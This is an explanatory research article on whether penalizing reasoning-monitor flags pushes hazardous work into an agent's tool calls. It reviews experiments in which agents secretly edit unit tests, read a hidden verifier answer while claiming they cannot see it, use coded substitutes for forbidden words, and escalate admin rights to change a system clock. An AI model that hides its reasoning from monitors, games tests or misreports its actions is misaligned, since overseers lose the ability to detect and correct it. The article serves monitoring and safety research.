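# Does training against reasoning monitors push hazardous work into tool calls?

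## What is the claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

The chain of thought (CoT) is the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts or answers. In CoT monitoring, a second language model, the CoT monitor, reads this text and flags signs of misconduct. AI companies already rely on CoT monitors to catch agents that cheat on coding tasks or try to access systems they aren't authorized to use.

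A developer can also train against the monitor by reducing the agent's reward when the monitor flags its reasoning. Agents trained this way can learn to misbehave without mentioning it. An agent with tools can also do hazardous work through tool calls, by sending searches, opening documents and running scripts. The claim is that training against a reasoning monitor would push hazardous work into these tool calls, a shift called displacement.

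### One agent, one task

Suppose a school asks an agent to choose a Friday in June for a class trip to a tidal island, which visitors reach on foot over a causeway that the sea covers twice a day. The bus arrives at 9.30 and leaves at 14.00. The agent first writes in its reasoning that the date depends on the tide and that it needs a tide table. Then it makes a tool call, a structured request to an outside program, here a search engine. The query is "tide times June" plus the island's name. The search returns a page of figures, which is added to the agent's context, the text the model reads to write its next word.

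The agent reasons again. The causeway is safe for three hours either side of low water. On 5 June low water is at 5.50 and 18.15, so the road is underwater for the whole visit. On 12 June it is at 11.40, so the road is dry from 8.40 to 14.40. The agent answers "12 June". The full record of the attempt, from the first line of reasoning to the answer, is called its trajectory.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes written reasoning as what lets a model break up a problem, plan the next step and pick a tool. However, a line in the prompt asking for fifty or more tool calls was enough to shift the balance from reasoning towards tool use in Anthropic's Claude models.

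Different researchers give monitors different parts of this record. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, compares two kinds of monitor. The action monitor receives tool calls and final outputs, which here are the query and "12 June", and the CoT monitor receives the reasoning as well. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, divides the record more finely. A CoT-only monitor receives only the two stretches of reasoning. An action-only monitor receives the query, the tide table and the answer. An all-messages monitor, the kind OpenAI generally uses in practice, receives everything.

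"CoT monitor" can mean a monitor that reads only the chain of thought or one that reads all messages. The difference matters a great deal for displacement, because only the second kind has access to a query about tides made in a tool call.

Guan and colleagues judge all of these by monitorability, meaning how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of the agent's behaviour from what it is shown. Monitorability depends on the monitor as much as on the text. For example, candid reasoning in French has low monitorability if the monitor can't read French.

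### Reading the reasoning and rewarding it

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training adjusts the network to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. In the basic version, the score depends only on the result. Training still shapes the reasoning, because it strengthens the chains of thought that lead to good answers, but it doesn't penalize any particular wording. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likens this to giving the model a private space where it can think without punishment. This is a large part of why people expect the reasoning to be candid.

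Reading leaves this arrangement alone. A monitor flags an attempt, then a person reviews it or the system blocks the action, and the network stays as it was. Putting the verdict into the reward is another matter. In the simplest form the reward becomes

R = T − λM

where T is the score for the task, M is 1 if the monitor objects to the chain of thought and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty.

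Suppose, as an unrealistic example, that the school's agent must not reason about tides. Let T be 1 if the class can cross and return, and let λ be 0.5. The attempt described above gets a reward of 0.5, while one that reaches the same answer, 12 June, without writing about tides gets 1. The formula has no term for how the agent arrived at the date. Over many training steps, the 0.5 difference in reward puts optimization pressure on what the agent writes.

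OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers against applying strong pressure of this kind, and the company has a policy of not grading chains of thought in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally broke this policy in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that the graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores for the reward, and notes that Anthropic has made the same mistake. Developers are also tempted to grade reasoning on purpose. For instance, a company that wants to show users the raw reasoning will want it to comply with its usage policies.

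### Where the worry comes from

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of the view that monitoring is useful but fragile. About forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere wrote this position paper, dated July 2025. They give two reasons why reading a chain of thought might work. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning (the necessity condition), and models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This tendency is only a habit, which training could break. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on each reason.

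They list several ways to lose the advantage. At larger scale, reinforcement learning on results alone might let the reasoning drift away from readable language. Developers might supervise the chain of thought directly. If the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning, rewarding final answers for looking good might indirectly make the reasoning look good too. New architectures might reason in strings of numbers instead of written text.

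Korbak and colleagues think some forms of supervision of reasoning could make models reason more safely, but how much pressure a chain of thought can take is still an open research question for them. In the meantime they want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train and release.

They caution that even on a hard task, the chain of thought may contain only the benign-looking part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden. This caveat bears on whether training pushes hazardous work into tool calls, because an agent with a search engine and a shell has more places where the hidden part could be.

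### The hypothesis in four links

The claim about tool calls is really a chain of claims, and each can fail separately.

1. The penalty changes what the agent writes more than what it does. Baker and colleagues saw this in coding agents. If it were false in general, penalized agents would simply stop the bad work and there would be nothing to displace.
2. Tools can carry the missing work. A query, a retrieved document or a script has to do what the written reasoning did, well enough that the agent still succeeds.
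3. Training finds this route before others. In the toy formula every unflagged success earns 1, however the agent came by it. The reward alone therefore cannot favour tool calls, and something else has to, such as the model trying that route more often or succeeding with it more reliably.
4. Overseers then see less. This would follow at once if they read only the chain of thought. If they read everything, the work has moved from one visible place to another, and the loss depends on whether a monitor finds queries and documents harder to interpret than reasoning.

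If each of the four links has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole claim has about a 24 per cent chance. Good evidence for the first link therefore does little to establish the last.

"Hazardous work" in this argument covers two different activities, one of which is gathering dangerous knowledge. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) say a monitor may need to detect which topics a model thinks about, including chemical and biological threats, separately from what the model outputs. Baker and colleagues mention a model that goes over the details of a dangerous chemical in its reasoning before refusing the request.

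The other is planning to cheat or to exceed permission. Cheating here mostly means reward hacking, which is earning the reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. An example of exceeding permission appears in the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During training, one agent had to publish a post with a specified update time on a test website, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser ran with administrator rights. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and it received a positive reward.

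The hypothesis fits reasoning about a toxic chemical more easily than planning to cheat on a test. Facts about the chemical are already in documents, often with the reasoning attached, and a search can return both. A plan to cheat on a particular test doesn't exist until the agent makes it. A search could return at most pieces of that plan, though a script or a notes file might contain all of it.

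### Four outcomes that look alike

After long training with the penalty on tides, the school's agent's chain of thought is now about bus fares and packed lunches, and the monitor raises no flag. There are four possible explanations.

The agent may have given up the work. It picks 5 June because the coach is cheaper that day, and the class arrives to find no road. When the topic is truly dangerous, the developer hopes the agent will give up the work.

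The agent may be doing the work inside the network without writing it down. In that case, it sends the same query as before, gets the same table, writes a line about sandwiches and answers "12 June". It compares low water with the bus times in its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, which a monitor that reads text cannot see. This is easy to believe when there are only two Fridays to compare, but harder to believe for a calculation with fifty steps.

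The model may also reword the work. "The road is free from 8.40 to 14.40 on the 12th" doesn't mention the sea. A reasonably good monitor would catch that, but it might not catch "the 12th is a green Friday". On its alignment blog, OpenAI distinguishes reasoning that lacks the relevant information from reasoning that contains it in a form the monitor cannot make out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has similar measures, called coverage and legibility. Coverage fails when the model leaves the work out of its reasoning, and legibility fails when the model rewords it. Neither failure requires intent to deceive, because the reward favours whatever escapes the flag, whether or not the model represents the monitor.

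Finally, the agent may have moved the work into its tool calls. It now searches for "which Fridays in June can you walk to the island between 9.30 and 14.00" and gets back a page of safe crossing times. It writes "the 12th suits the bus" and answers. The search engine and whoever compiled the page now do the comparison that used to fill the chain of thought. As in the silent case, the information is missing from the reasoning, but anyone who reads the query can still find it in the trajectory.

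These four agents can't be told apart from their chains of thought alone. The final answer can identify the agent that gave up, unless it guessed correctly. The record of tool calls helps distinguish the other three, but a search about tides also appears in the ordinary run and the silent one, so such a search alone doesn't show displacement. Displacement is a change in where the work gets done, so detecting it requires a comparison with the same kind of agent, trained without the penalty, on the same tasks. An experimenter could then limit the search engine to returning raw tide tables. The agent that works silently would still choose 12 June, while the agent that had come to depend on its queries would start to get the date wrong.

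## What happens to an agent's reasoning when training penalizes what it says?

The argument starts from the claim that a penalty changes what an agent writes more than what it does. Baker and colleagues tested this in the second half of their paper by training a reasoning model, less capable than OpenAI's best at the time, on coding tasks. In each task, the agent received a small codebase in which some unit tests (short programs that check whether a piece of code works) were failing. It viewed and edited the files through tool calls and earned the reward if every test passed.

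The researchers needed a form of cheating that a program could detect, so they instructed the agent not to change the tests but left it able to do so. An attempt counted as cheating if the finished codebase passed every test with the agent's changes to the tests in place, but failed at least one after the researchers reversed those changes. This definition misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers straight into the code, so the measured rate is a lower bound. However, the researchers found on inspection that editing the tests was the cheat that agents learned most easily.

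They first trained an agent on test results alone. It soon learned to edit the tests because that was easier than fixing the code, and it cheated more as training went on. It also described its cheating openly in its reasoning. In an example that OpenAI published, the agent writes in its reasoning that it can skip all the tests with a certain function, drafts the function there, and then sends the same lines as a file edit. A monitor running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the reasoning alone, and its recall (the share of cheating attempts it flagged) was close to 100 per cent by the middle of training. Recall rose without any retraining of the monitor because the agent had begun to describe its cheating more explicitly.

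### The same cheat without the announcement

Baker and colleagues then trained another agent with the monitor's verdict in the reward. Passing the tests was no longer enough, and the attempt also had to leave the monitor silent. If T is 1 when all tests pass and M is 1 when the monitor raises a flag, this amounts to

R = T(1 − M)

An honest repair or a cheat gets a reward of 1 if the monitor doesn't flag it. Any flagged attempt gets 0, even an honest repair by an agent that only considered cheating.

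The penalized agent wrote more honest solutions than the baseline agent throughout training, and it cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero.

In OpenAI's example from this agent, one test expects a counter to be zero. In its reasoning, the agent wanders through possible causes and settles on a fix to the code, "or test adapted to behavior". It then replaces the check in the test with a line that does nothing. A suspicious reader might pause at the quoted phrase, but it is much less explicit than an open plan to skip all the tests.

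A developer could also use the monitor as a filter, without training against it. The researchers simulated this by letting each agent retry a task until the monitor accepted an attempt, up to 32 attempts. How well a filter works depends almost entirely on its recall, the share of cheating attempts it flags. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60 of 100 attempts cheat and the monitor never flags an honest one. With 95 per cent recall, it accepts 3 cheating attempts and 40 honest ones, so about 7 per cent of the accepted attempts are cheating. With zero recall, it accepts all 100, and 60 per cent are cheating.

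Midway through training, the baseline agent often produced 32 attempts that the monitor would all reject. That is inconvenient, but a developer would at least know something was wrong. The penalized agent could always produce an attempt the monitor would accept. Early in training, its accepted attempts contained more honest solutions than the baseline agent's and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, the cheats among its accepted attempts rose quickly, while the baseline agent's stayed low.

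Light pressure helped, but longer pressure did harm. The researchers could see the turning point only because they had set a trap that let them count cheats without relying on the monitor. For most real tasks nobody has such a count, so a developer who planned to stop at that point wouldn't know when they had reached it.

The penalty barely changed the agent's tool calls. Both the baseline agent and the penalized agent cheated by editing the tests, using the same kind of file edit, but only the baseline agent announced it. The penalized agent therefore concealed its cheating rather than moving it into tool calls.

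One could argue that the drafting moved from the reasoning to the edit, because the baseline agent composed its cheat in the reasoning and copied it into the edit, while the penalized agent composed its cheat in the edit itself. The penalized agent also added a comment to its edit excusing the change on the grounds that the counter may be 0 or 1. However, the baseline agent wrote an excuse in its edit too, blaming a component that nobody had implemented, and two examples can't show a trend. Baker and colleagues measured whether the final codebase cheated and whether the monitor flagged the reasoning. Neither measure covers how much planning or explaining the agent did inside its edits.

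The cheats were also very simple. Deleting one check from a test takes little thought, so the agent lost almost nothing when it stopped writing about it. Baker and colleagues say that cheats this simple could succeed only because the monitor saw the reasoning and not the edits, a setup they chose to study the chain of thought in isolation. They expect more complex cheats to be much harder for an agent to carry out without reasoning about them openly, but they also expect this difficulty to lessen as models improve.

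### How much pressure does it take?

In that experiment, the monitor could cancel the whole reward on every attempt. The accidental grading of chains of thought at OpenAI and Anthropic was much weaker. According to Redwood Research, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Anthropic exposed the chains of thought of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8 per cent of training episodes.

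To look for damage, OpenAI checked whether access to the reasoning changed the graders' scores, and found no easily measurable effect. It also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. To address the possibility of a smaller effect, it cited its own experiments, in which different amounts of deliberate pressure did not change various properties of the reasoning.

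Redwood's reviewer, who had access to a draft, wrote that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose that a model says it wants power in 0.1 per cent of the graded trajectories, and that the grader penalizes it only in those. The model could learn to stop saying so, and neither of OpenAI's checks would detect the change. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3 per cent. But companies like OpenAI do so much training that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed the training in almost any published experiment on the subject.

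Strong pressure can hide simple cheating, but weak pressure had no visible effect on average. Nobody has published results showing how the effect changes between the two levels. As Redwood describes them, OpenAI's checks also don't compare the models' tool calls with and without the grading.

### Penalties on the answer also clean the reasoning

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that penalizing only the output doesn't keep the chain of thought candid. When they penalized a model for writing something in its output, the model tended to stop writing it in its chain of thought too. They call this feedback spillover.

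They give two causes, and both are easiest to see in the training rule. Return to the formula from the school trip, R = T − λM, but let the monitor now read only the final answer. After each attempt, the simplest version of reinforcement learning changes the network's weights by an amount proportional to

(T − λM)(g₁ + g₂)

Here g₁ is the change that would make the chain of thought more likely, and g₂ is the change that would make the output more likely, given that chain of thought. The reward multiplies both. Expanding the product gives the term −λM·g₁, so whenever the monitor flags the output, training makes the preceding chain of thought less likely, even though the monitor never read it.

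Suppose the school's agent reasons about low water and then answers "12 June, because low water is at 11.40". The monitor flags the answer for mentioning tides. Language models generate each word based on the words before it, so an agent that has just reasoned about tides is more likely to mention them in its answer. Chains of thought that avoid tides are more often followed by answers the monitor doesn't flag. They earn more reward on average, so training makes them more common. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover.

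The other cause, parametric spillover, remains even without that term. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this effect. The same weights produce everything the agent writes, so an adjustment that keeps tides out of its answers may carry over to the rest of its writing.

Each cause has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes the offending term, so that the chain of thought is reinforced for the task score alone:

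T·g₁ + (T − λM)·g₂

To counter parametric spillover, the researchers used two networks, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that writes the output. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo first proposed this arrangement. It keeps the penalty on outputs from altering the mind through shared weights. But the mind can still learn to produce thoughts that lead the face to answers that avoid the penalty, so the two remedies work best together.

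Drori and colleagues tested all this in three settings, with ten runs for each condition. In two of them the model had no tools. One of these was a quiz in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, received a question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers had chosen the correct answer at random, so only the hint could reveal it. When they penalized outputs that mentioned the hint, the model kept using it but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. With both remedies, the model mentioned the hint about as often as an unpenalized model, but its reward fell close to zero.

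In the other setting, a larger Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The obvious method is to write out the expanded derivative and then factor it, but the researchers penalized outputs that contained the expanded form. The product rule makes it possible to avoid writing it. In a smaller example, (x − 1)²(x + 2), expanding first gives the derivative 3x² − 3, which then has to be factored. The product rule instead gives 2(x − 1)(x + 2) + (x − 1)², and taking out the factor (x − 1) leads to 3(x − 1)(x + 1). The prompt included worked examples of the product rule, which the model ignored before training.

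Under the penalty, the full expression almost vanished from the chain of thought, while the model kept solving the problems. With both remedies, the expression reappeared in about 26 per cent of cases, with almost no loss of reward. A reader objected that a model which no longer writes the expression isn't hiding anything, and the researchers agreed that the model had changed its method and not obfuscated. The result is still relevant to displacement because it shows that a penalty can change how a model does its work as well as how it describes it.

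### The terminal task

The remaining setting, in which the model had a tool, is the closest to the situation the displacement hypothesis describes. An earlier account appears in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, from the same project.

The model, Qwen3-4B in the earlier version, has a terminal and a directory with one file in it, a short program called a verifier. It receives a grid of zeros and ones and has to find the size of the largest island, or connected group of ones. It submits an answer by running the verifier with its number. It can also run ordinary shell commands, and the output of each command is added to its context. The verifier compares the submitted number with the correct answer, which is stored in the verifier file, so the model can read the answer with a single command.

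The researchers then made the puzzle impossible to solve honestly by adding a random nonzero whole number to the stored answer. If the largest island has three cells and the random number is 4, the verifier accepts only 7, so a model that counts correctly fails. To pass reliably, a model has to read the answer from the file or rewrite the file to accept any answer.

In each turn, the model wrote a chain of thought, a short explanation for the user, and a command. The penalty applied only to the explanation. In one version, the model lost reward for using the words "ground truth", the name of the stored answer. In another, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the explanations mentioned reading the verifier. This judge saw neither the commands nor the chain of thought.

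With one penalty, the words "ground truth" almost disappeared from the chain of thought, with no loss of performance, and the model typically wrote "answer" instead. With the judge's penalty, the model mentioned reading the verifier less often in both its explanations and its reasoning. Its pass rate was 82.6 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent without the penalty.

After the model stopped mentioning the file, it must still have read it or tampered with it in most attempts, because an honest count could never pass. In the transcripts, the researchers also saw that in most attempts under the judge's penalty, the model's explanation claimed it couldn't see the verifier's code, while the model read that code in the same turn. They never saw this in the unpenalized runs. So the command persisted, although the evidence is the pass rate and the researchers' reading of transcripts, as the research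 note has no count of commands.

Early in training, the model would write in its chain of thought that the file set the answer to 7 and wonder whether that matched the grid. Later, it recounted the island from scratch and didn't mention the verifier. That count cannot produce the number the verifier accepts. The model had that number in its context from the output of its terminal command, but its written reasoning no longer showed where the submitted answer came from.

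The model was already reading the file through a tool call before anyone penalized it, and the penalty removed its talk about the command. The clean chain of thought and the hidden work in a tool call strongly resemble displacement, but displacement would require the commands to take on something the reasoning used to do. For instance, the model might begin to write comments to itself in its commands, or run a script to compare the grid with the stored answer. It could have done either without penalty because the judge couldn't see the commands. Comparing the commands in penalized and unpenalized runs would show whether it did, but the note gives only pass rates and judge scores.

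A reader who replied to the note urged caution because reading a file takes hardly any reasoning, the model trained on a single task, and cheating was the only way to succeed. The reward was also about as close as possible to grading the reasoning without looking at it. The reader added that training had reduced the judge's measure of verifier talk in the reasoning only from about 0.32 to 0.13, while lowering the pass rate by 11 percentage points. One of the researchers answered that a run four times as long had brought the measure down to 0.05 with a pass rate of 87 per cent. The effect seems to grow with training, though the evidence for this is a single run.

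Others suspected that the effect occurred because the model was small. A small model may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its answer, so a penalty on one would also affect the other, while a larger model might keep them apart. In the published version, Drori and colleagues used the somewhat larger Qwen3-8B, and the effect remained. When they penalized the word "verifier", the share of chains of thought containing it fell to about zero while the reward stayed at its maximum. With both remedies, the share was about 85 per cent at the same reward. The change was much smaller with a language model as judge. In that test, 17 per cent of chains of thought were flagged without a penalty, 6 per cent with one, and 21 per cent with both remedies. Qwen3-8B and the earlier model are both tiny by the standards of current commercial systems, so it is still unclear whether a much larger model would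 show the same effect.

### When there is no reasoning to clean

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer coding problems without any chain of thought, in a setting where it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They penalized the model when a monitor flagged its output. They used two kinds of monitor: a language model that read the answer, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations. The model still ended up cheating in most runs.

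With a language model as judge, 29 per cent of the model's cheating answers had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5 per cent without a monitor. Comments inside the code didn't become more common. The explanations made the cheat look innocent, and the judge could see them. Their link with the judge's mistakes was statistically detectable but very weak, so they probably account for only a small part of the evasion.

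Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. A simulated monitor that was right only 70 per cent of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The model can't learn to exploit random errors, but real monitors' errors have patterns that it learns to exploit during training. The errors of a monitor that reads only the chain of thought are particularly regular, because it misses everything the agent does in its tool calls. Wong and colleagues couldn't test whether an agent would learn to do its thinking in tool calls, because their set-up had no reasoning to move there.

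### Substitutes for forbidden words

In the terminal task, the model could drop its remarks about the file because the task didn't require them. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks in which the written reasoning contributes to the answer. Steganography is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text. The researchers penalized the chain of thought directly, using a simple program that searched it for forbidden strings. Their models had no tools, so there were no tool calls to measure.

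In one task, a small model had to multiply two numbers, and training penalized it for writing the multiplication sign. The model kept multiplying in the same way but replaced the sign with a word. When the researchers forbade that word and several others, it switched to another symbol, and when they extended the list to about seventy entries, it used one that wasn't on the list.

In another task, the model had to follow a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". In the successful runs, it used arbitrary letters for the two sides. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers began the model's reasoning for it with a fixed letter, regardless of the coin's actual state. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they began the reasoning in the same format but without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98 per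 cent. The model was therefore still using its written reasoning, in a form that the program didn't recognize.

In a third task, about what the characters in a story know and believe, the researchers penalized the model for using certain characters' names. Its performance dropped as the names disappeared, then recovered as it adopted nicknames, initials and other replacements. It also used replacements for names that had never appeared in training, so a habit learned from penalties on some words can spread to related words that were not penalized.

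Compared with the other experiments, this suggests that what happens to penalized reasoning depends on whether the model needs it to complete the task. The coding agents and the terminal model could succeed without writing about the cheat, and they left it out. Skaf and colleagues' models needed the information in their written reasoning and kept it there in different terms. Only reasoning that the model needs would have to move into tool calls or elsewhere.

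The study is limited by its monitor, a program that searches for strings and is much cruder than a language model. Skaf and colleagues note that reasoning which escapes one monitor may not escape a stronger one. Most people, for example, would understand a nickname that a string search misses. The study also used small models and toy tasks. In the coin task, only one of three final runs found a working substitute, even after the researchers had tuned the training extensively. They had also penalized very short responses so that the model couldn't stop reasoning. The model learned faster when the prompt suggested a code or when the researchers mixed successful examples into its training. A model already knows synonyms but has to discover an arbitrary code, and Skaf and colleagues take these results as weak evidence that current models have trouble doing so on their own.

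The same paper describes some reasoning that did move. The model in the story task normally writes its reasoning between two tags, and the researchers could have penalized only the text between them. They found that the model frequently put more of its reasoning outside the tags, where the penalty wouldn't apply. So they treated everything before the word "Answer" as reasoning and penalized any attempt that broke this format. They don't say how often the model wrote outside the tags, or how often an unpenalized model does, so some of this may have been habit. Still, this is the only case they describe in these experiments of reasoning appearing where the penalty didn't cover it, and the model needed no tool to put it there.

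## Why would the penalty push work into tool calls rather than somewhere else?

In the experiments so far, penalized models mostly omitted or reworded the reasoning that triggered the penalty. An agent with tools could also avoid the penalty by moving the work into tool calls. Whether it learns to do so depends on how much reward this brings compared with the other options, and on how often the agent tries it initially.

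### When two rewards conflict

Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind (2026) propose a framework for predicting when training will make a chain of thought (CoT) harder to monitor. They split the reward into a CoT reward, which depends only on the text of the reasoning, as a monitor's penalty does, and an output reward, which depends only on the result, such as whether the tests pass. The CoT reward acts on the text, while the output reward acts on the computation behind it, because the model has to do whatever work the result requires. They assume that the text and the computation match when training starts, because current models tend to write down the critical steps when they solve hard problems.

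The two rewards conflict if text that earns a high CoT reward can't describe the computation that earns a high output reward. Baker and colleagues' penalized coding agent faced this conflict. The rewards are orthogonal if some text satisfies both. For example, if a developer rewarded reasoning in capital letters, the agent could still write in capitals that it was about to hack the tests. The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model do work that improves its results, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a derivation.

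A developer can make this classification before any training. Kaufmann and colleagues tested its predictions on two tasks. In the first, a model tracked the state of a coin through a series of flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the second, the model put a backdoor (a hidden weakness) into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. They paired each task with different CoT rewards. Monitorability fell sharply under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. One of the conflicting rewards in the coin task was a length penalty. It didn't target reasoning about the coin, but it made the model abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer be sure what the model was reasoning about.

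Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize than the others. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to models' strong tendency to reason openly, which only strong pressure can overcome. They think this tendency helps explain why models in some earlier studies never learned to obfuscate, even though the reward favoured it.

### What a search engine does to the conflict

If the school's agent has only a tide table, it faces a conflict. It must compare low tide with the bus times to find the right Friday, but the penalty applies to any text that describes the comparison.

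If a search engine makes that comparison for the agent, "the 12th suits the bus" fairly describes the work the agent still does itself. By the framework's definitions, most of the conflict is gone, because a chain of thought can now escape the penalty and still match the agent's remaining computation. Kaufmann and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow. If conflict is what makes such rewards hard to optimize, a tool that removes the conflict should make them easier to optimize.

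A little conflict remains because the agent still has to think of the query. If one short question is enough, it can probably do that without writing out its reasoning. That would be harder in an investigation that takes ten queries, each depending on the last answer.

The argument also depends on how hard it is for a model to avoid the penalty in other ways. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent when similar instructions applied to its final output. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, none of the thirteen models tested exceeded 15.4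 per cent on reasoning, and models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

If an agent can control its queries as well as it controls its outputs, changing what it searches for should be much easier than changing how it thinks. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues compared control over reasoning with control over final outputs, not queries. They also measured how well models obeyed an instruction, not what a penalty can teach over thousands of training steps. Skaf and colleagues' small models did learn to replace forbidden words. Reasoning may also become easier for models to control. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

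### The nearest way out

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an older idea in AI alignment about where penalized behaviour goes. If a system prefers some action X and receives a penalty meant to rule X out, it may next choose the action most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report a related result in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and counted any even digit as a correct label for an even image, so the task had many perfect solutions. Reinforcement learning tended towards solutions close to the network's original behaviour, while supervised training, in which the network copies answers that somebody else has chosen, could move it much further away. They think this is because reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it can only change how often the model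 does things it already does.

Neither idea implies that work will move into tool calls in particular. For Baker and colleagues' coding agent, the nearest unpenalized behaviour was making the same edit without announcing it. Writing a slightly fuller query is a small change for an agent that already runs twenty searches per task, but a large one for an agent that has never used its search tool. Shenfeld and colleagues' principle also concerns solutions that score equally well, and in practice the ways of avoiding the penalty will differ in reward.

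### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. The agent has four ways of working. The average reward for each is its chance of success, minus the chance that the monitor flags it, minus any deduction for using the tool. The monitor reads only the chain of thought. Vague wording succeeds less often than open reasoning because the agent sometimes loses track of what it meant.

| Way of working | Share of attempts at the start | Success | Flagged | Tool cost | Average reward | First push |
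|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.015 |
| Vague wording | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.015 |
| Search | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | +0.006 |
| Giving up | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.006 |

Without the penalty, open reasoning would earn 0.90 and search 0.80, so training would not favour search. The penalty on text takes 0.80 away from open reasoning and almost nothing from search, so training can come to favour search even though nobody has rewarded using the tool.

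The last column comes from the policy gradient, the family of training rules behind most reinforcement learning of language models. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give its form for the simplest case, where each option has its own adjustable score and a higher score means a higher probability. Training changes the score of each option by an amount proportional to

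p(R − R̄)

where p is the option's current probability, R its reward and R̄ the mean reward over all attempts. Here R̄ is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.70, or 0.117. The push on vague wording is 0.04 × 0.383, about 0.015. The push on search is 0.01 × 0.583, about 0.006. Search pays more, but the agent tries vague wording four times as often, so vague wording grows first.

Vague wording's lead then reinforces itself. Repeating the rule in small steps brings vague wording to more than 95 per cent of attempts, while search climbs to a little over 3 per cent and then falls back to about 1. As long as some attempts still use open reasoning or give up, they keep the mean below 0.50, so vague wording is still better than average, and its large share strengthens the push towards it. Search gains on vague wording only when those poor attempts have almost disappeared. Search eventually overtakes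 it, but only after more than ten times as much training as vague wording needed to overtake open reasoning.

Mei and Osband describe the same trap with other numbers. Their three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner initially chooses them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Standard policy gradient drifts towards an inferior option and takes over 7,000 iterations to escape it.

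A different rule gives a different order, however. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, analyse tool use with an idealized rule under which the probability itself changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(R − R̄)

Each option's percentage growth now depends only on its reward, however rare the option is. With the invented numbers, search catches up with vague wording when each makes up about 29 per cent of attempts and open reasoning still makes up 41 per cent. So the prediction that vague wording comes first depends on which rule is used. Both rules also treat the options as separate, but in a language model they share weights, so training that changes one also changes the others.

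The result in this example depends on what the monitor reads. If it also reads queries and flags half of the searches, search earns 0.85 − 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.30, which is less than vague wording earns. The two earn the same when the monitor flags 30 per cent of searches. A real monitor might not do that well on queries, but it wouldn't need to be very good to remove search's advantage in this example.

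### What displacement needs

Write S for the chance of success, F for the chance of a flag and c for the tool cost. Search beats another way of working that uses no tool when

S(search) − F(search) − c > S(other) − F(other)

The tool therefore has to work. If search succeeded only 60 per cent of the time in the example, it would earn 0.45 and vague wording would beat it under either rule. From their idealized rule, Hu and colleagues derive how the share I of attempts that use a tool changes during training that rewards only correct answers:

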